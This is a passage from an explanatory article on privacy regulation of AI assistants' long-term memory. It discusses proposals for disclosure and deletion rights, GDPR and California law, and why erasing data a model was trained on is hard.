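Gârbacea argued that users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learnt about them. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose all the information about a user that can influence an assistant's future behaviour. If a user deleted something, the assistant could no longer retrieve it or use it in answers or actions. The researchers also want regulators to encourage companies to leave memory off until the user turns it on. Their main reason is that a right to delete is of little use to people who don't know what the company has stored.

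Existing law already gives users some access and control. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and Dash and colleagues' participants used this right to obtain their memory entries. But the entries came in files of conversations and software messages that the researchers had to search with a program, rather than on a page that a user could read and edit. The GDPR and California's consumer privacy act also give people deletion rights. Both laws cover personal data in general, and Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators treat assistants' long-term memory as subject to them.

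Any such rule would have to define what counts as information that can influence behaviour. If an assistant can search every old chat, a complete disclosure would have to include all of them. The 65 people with memory entries in Dash and colleagues' data had sent an average of about 350 messages each, counting only the conversations in which ChatGPT saved something. Few people would read that much to find one wrong preference. A short summary is easier to check, but it leaves things out. A rule that covered only saved entries might encourage companies to save fewer and rely more on searching old chats, where no list would show what the assistant had inferred.

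Deletion is harder still if a company has trained a model on the user's conversations. OpenAI says it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Deleting a saved memory doesn't retrain a model that has already learned from it. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that correcting or erasing such data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.
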